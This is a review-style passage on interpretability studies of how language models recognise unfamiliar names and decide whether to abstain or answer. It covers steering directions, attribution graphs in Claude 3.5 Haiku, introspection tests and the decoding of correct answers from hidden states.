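Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared the direction that detects invented names with the one that makes the model decline to answer. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe on the last token of the prompt separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Yet the model made up answers to about 70 per cent of questions about invented things.

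The angle between the two directions was about 83 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.12. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a second detecting direction, calculated from average hidden states, the cosine was −0.06. The researchers also amplified a feature at layer 22 that fired on 88 per cent of the invented names and none of the real ones. The model declined no more often, even when the feature was at 50 times its normal activity.

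The figure of 0.12 might be somewhat different with other word lists, because Galeone and colleagues built both directions from the model's output weights for typical opening words. The detecting direction contrasts "Unfortunately" and "There" with "Paris" and "The", and the declining direction contrasts "No" and "cannot" with "Yes" and "The". Steering with the first detecting direction still gave some control, cutting made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. Steering with that direction turned 15 degrees towards the declining one raised abstention from 13 to 60 per cent on 30 new questions about plausible invented names, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", and the model wrongly declined one of 55 real questions. On 20 other invented names, however, the turned direction made the model decline only one more question than the original direction did, so the turn itself may have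 added little.

Steering along one direction can affect another at right angles to it, because later layers can turn activity along the first into activity along the second. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports an example from Gemma-4-12B. The cosine between the model's familiarity and refusal directions was −0.14, but steering with the familiarity direction raised abstention on well-known Polish athletes from 24 to 100 per cent and lowered it on obscure and invented ones from 73 per cent to zero. Random directions of the same size never made the model decline and often made its output nonsensical. Galeone and colleagues likewise found that the angle does not predict whether steering will work.

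| Study | What it changed | Layer | Strength | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Unknown-entity feature, from the name onwards | 15 | About 2 times the size of the residual stream | Rose to nearly 100% |
| Che and Li | The same feature, at the end of the name only | 15 | Top of its normal range | Rose 1.5 points |
| Galeone and colleagues | A different feature for invented names | 22 | Up to 50 times its own activity | None |
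| Brzezinka | Familiarity direction, at every token | 30 (larger model) | About 0.1 to 0.4 times the size of the hidden state | Went to 0% or 100% |

The results of Ferrando and colleagues and of Galeone and colleagues can both be correct. The heads that extract facts from the name in Gemma 2 2B are in layers 18 and 20, so a change at layer 22 comes too late to affect the information they extract. The two strengths are also on different scales, so 50 times a feature's own activity may still be less than twice the size of the residual stream.

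Brzezinka used much lower steering strengths than Ferrando and colleagues, but he steered at every token, including those of the answer as the model produced it. As he acknowledges, his results show that the direction can control abstention but leave open whether the model's own familiarity signal normally does so.

### How far invented names give themselves away

Galeone and colleagues chose names that were clearly not real, such as Norlandia and Karvistan, so a probe could have achieved perfect detection by learning to recognise their odd spelling. They counter that a single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly (0.993), but obscure names can have unusual spellings too.

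To measure how well spelling alone separates real names from invented ones, Brzezinka made up 240 Polish names that followed the language's normal word forms and matched real names in token count. A classifier that used only the letters told the two groups apart with an AUROC of up to 0.786, while probes on the hidden states of four models reached 0.859 to 0.934. The hidden states therefore contain more than spelling, but without this comparison researchers would credit the model with recognising names when much of the signal was in the letters. Ferrando and colleagues' main dataset has less of this problem because its unknown names are real, which may be one reason their features look less accurate.

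A model can also carry a signal of whether a name is familiar and still never decline to answer. Of Brzezinka's four models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined. The other three answered all 1,600 times, although probes could tell real names from invented ones in each model. Gemma's abstentions depended on the type of question as well as on familiarity. It declined 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, and 3 per cent of questions about real cities.

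### When an intervention creates hallucinations

Counting abstentions can also hide what an intervention does to the answers. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, ICML workshop, 2026) repeated the search for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature, at layer 31, separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, about as well as ordinary probes. Steering with it did not make the model better at choosing which questions to decline.

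Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, 0.3 per cent of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of removing random sets of 200. Its size alone does not show that there is a mechanism matching the model's refusals to its knowledge, because the removal made the model invent more answers. When Claude marked the answers, wrong answers about known names had risen from 62 to 77 per cent, and correct ones had fallen from 8 per cent to zero.

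Random controls could not have revealed this, because they show only that the chosen features matter more than others. Ferrando and colleagues could not have detected it in their main steering test either, because they searched for refusal phrases and did not check whether the remaining answers were correct. Before Vicentino's intervention, the model answered only 8 per cent of questions about "known" names correctly, so the result shows little about names the model knows well.

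## How recognising a name switches off the "can't answer" response

A model that retrieves nothing about an unfamiliar name still has to produce a next word, so it can either guess or decline to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced what determines the response in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Without any dialogue formatting, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to name one. Chat training had presumably added something that suppresses the guess.

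### The circuit on two prompts

The researchers first trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the output. The graph keeps Haiku's attention patterns fixed and adds error terms for whatever the features miss. Because the graph describes a stand-in for Haiku, the researchers tested it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

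On the Batkin question, features for sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and produces the apology. In other text, the "can't answer" features activate where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information. They appear to be on by default, because features that respond to almost any chat between a user and an assistant activate them directly. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. These unfamiliar-name features also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears, because they respond to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names.

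When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate other features that represent known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so the researchers had to compare the two prompts to find the suppressed ones.

The model declines to answer about Batkin because no recognised name has switched off the "can't answer" features, so this circuit doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unknown. The unknown-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma might work similarly, which would explain how it can fire on names the model has never seen.

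### When a familiar name lets a guess through

When Haiku was asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When it was asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined to name one.

None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough for the model to answer, even though it had no correct answer. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features on all four prompts.

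| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate unknown-name features | Does not decline |
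| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activate known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names one he did not write | Strongly suppress known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the circuit, but activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, which the circuit predicts it should. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li similarly found that the entity features in Gemma had little effect at normal strength.

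The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successes. The transcoder may also misrepresent the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings are known, that a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. The link from the chat format to the "can't answer" features, which appears direct, could therefore be a longer chain in the model.

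Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't quite fit, because the model seems to have used his field to pick a plausible paper. It looks more like the errors Cheang and colleagues call "associated", which probes tend to miss because they mainly detect recall.

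### Familiar names and unreliable answers

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both familiarity and correct answers in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Measuring both can show how often one occurs without the other, which a single wrong citation cannot. He asked each model, in Polish, who 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were.

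A probe at the end of the prompt separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so the result doesn't depend on odd spellings in the invented names.

The answers were much less reliable. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes and had Claude mark them. The table shows how many athletes each model described correctly all five times. The strict marking also failed some answers because a length limit had cut them off, so he added a more lenient marking.

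| Model | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

The smaller models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Among the famous athletes, nothing Brzezinka measured in the hidden states reliably predicted which ones a model would get right. The best result from a comparison of adequate size was an AUROC of 0.93 for a probe on the 11B model, but that comparison included only nine athletes with wrong answers.

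The four Bielik models also almost never decline. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may discourage abstention but does not prevent it. With the same prompt, Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and for 7 of the famous ones. Brzezinka attributes the difference to how the developers trained the models. Bielik has the familiarity signal, but its training seems not to have connected that signal to abstention, whereas Anthropic's training of Haiku apparently did.

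### Whether this is introspection

In Haiku, the mechanism that signals whether the model knows an entity appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about that entity. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model could therefore give sensible answers about its own knowledge without examining its own activations. When Haiku declines to name Batkin's sport, for example, it may not have searched its memory and noticed that nothing was there.

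Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it is accurate and causally depends on that state. The model must also represent being in that state internally, and not just infer the state from its own earlier output. Haiku's apology to the user depends on whether the name activates the known-entity features. But nothing in the circuit, as described, represents a search for Batkin's sport that found nothing.

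Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, give an example of a reliable report made without introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passed a threshold. It would often be right, but it would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense. A familiarity check could work the same way. They also cite psychological research in which people seemed to have insight into what they had memorised but were relying on cues such as familiarity.

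Lindsey's own evidence for introspection comes from a different experiment, in which he added the direction for a concept to Claude's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. Singh and colleagues tried a similar test on four open models and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported an injection in those trials too, so they may have been detecting something unusual, regardless of its source. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude because outside researchers cannot change its activations.

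### Abstention as a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give a different account of why models answer when they should abstain. They studied ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Just before its first word, a model gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*, which it then converts into a probability. The researchers collected the tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all the others as the beginning of an answer. They defined the *commit-abstain margin* as

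margin = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

If the best answering token has a logit of 15 and the best abstaining token has 13, the margin is +2 and the model leans towards answering. If the abstaining token has 16 instead, the margin is −1 and the model leans towards abstaining. In 97.6 per cent of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the models answered or abstained.

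The test questions came from three sets. One contains open questions with no definite answer, another has questions about passages that lack the answer, and the third has questions that need several documents, one of which the dataset's makers removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

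Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the margin is the sum of their contributions plus a constant. To find the components that matter, the researchers gave every head and MLP an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed all the gates open, and another pushed them all closed. The components whose gates resisted the push make up the "circuit", about 5 per cent of all heads and MLPs in a typical model.

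Over about the first 80 per cent of the layers, contributions towards answering accumulated even on questions where the model eventually abstained. The margin in favour of answering then fell sharply on those questions, but kept rising for a time on the unanswerable questions that the model answered. If the earlier layers contribute +6 and the last ones −4, for example, the final margin is +2 and the model answers.

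Nguyen and colleagues then amplified the components they had labelled as favouring answers or abstention, by up to three times. They also trained a small classifier, which they called a "policy", to decide when to abstain based on the circuit's contributions.

| Condition | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-favouring components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
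| Abstention-favouring components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Policy | 12.7% | About 25% |

(The last figure follows from the policy's overall accuracy.)

Amplifying either group of components had the expected effect, and the effects were similar in size. The two groups differed only at extreme strengths. Amplifying the answer-favouring components tenfold nearly eliminated wrong abstentions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions when the abstention-favouring components were amplified a thousandfold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signal is inherently weaker. However, a component amplified that much outweighs nearly everything else in the hidden state, so these results are poor evidence about how the model normally works.

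Removing either group of components made the models answer more often. This was expected for the abstention-favouring components, where more decisions changed from abstaining to answering than the reverse (17.1 against 7.8 per cent). It was puzzling for the answer-favouring components, because removing them should have made the models abstain more (31.7 per cent changed to answering, against 3.4 per cent to abstaining). Removing them also lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random components. The gates' training rewarded telling the two kinds of question apart, so a component's label reflects how its contribution differs between them, which may not match its overall effect. The answer-favouring components seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable.

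The policy raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2 to 81.4 per cent, mostly by declining fewer answerable questions. The unchanged models declined answerable questions slightly more often than they answered unanswerable ones, so a late correction that is too weak explains only about half of their errors. A classifier trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, but an existing detector trained on whole hidden states reached about 79 per cent. On two new question sets, the policy beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points.

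In Haiku, abstention is on until recognition turns it off, while in these open models answering builds up first and abstention comes in later layers. The findings may not conflict, because different developers trained the models and may have taught them to decline in different ways. The methods also measure different things. A "can't answer" feature could be active in early layers but affect the output only through later ones, and Nguyen and colleagues would count that effect as late.

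The questions also differ. The model can begin to recognise "Michael Jordan" as soon as it has processed the name, but to find that a passage lacks an answer, it must compare the passage with the question, which could take more layers. A question the passage doesn't answer is also different from one whose answer the model never learned, such as which sport Batkin plays. Running the margin analysis on questions about known and unknown names would show how much of the difference comes from the questions.

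### Right answers that the model does not select

Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the Karpathy citation. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested whether models that answer wrongly sometimes have the right answer inside them. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted an answer as a failure when the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice among tokens containing letters or digits.

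For each failure, they checked whether the right token could be decoded from the middle layers. It had to score higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. With eight alternatives, guessing would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. When they converted the hidden states directly into token scores, the right token passed in 23 to 42 per cent of failures, depending on the model. With a trained probe, it passed in 27 to 31 per cent, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for a control probe trained on random labels.

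The decoding methods often disagreed about which failures had the right answer in their hidden states. The two methods above and a third, which first corrects the hidden states for their depth in the network, agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures. In most of these cases, it is therefore too strong to say that the model knew the answer. The hidden states contain some evidence for the right answer, but how often a researcher finds it depends on the method.

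To see what the right answer lacked when the model failed, Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state. They raised its component along the right token's direction to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the right token the top choice in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. The edit requires knowing the right answer, so it cannot correct a model in use. Among failures where the right token started about equally far behind, the edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often when direct conversion had found the answer in the middle layers than when it had not.

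The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model gives the right answer. Researchers found facts that a model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another, then copied the hidden state from about three quarters of the way through the successful run into the failing one. This recovered the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the copied state came from a different question. In these recovered cases, the model had stored the fact, but one format did not activate it strongly enough.

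A correct first token often didn't lead to a correct full answer. When the models continued writing after the edit to the final hidden state, they gave a correct full answer for only 31 to 38 per cent of the failures.
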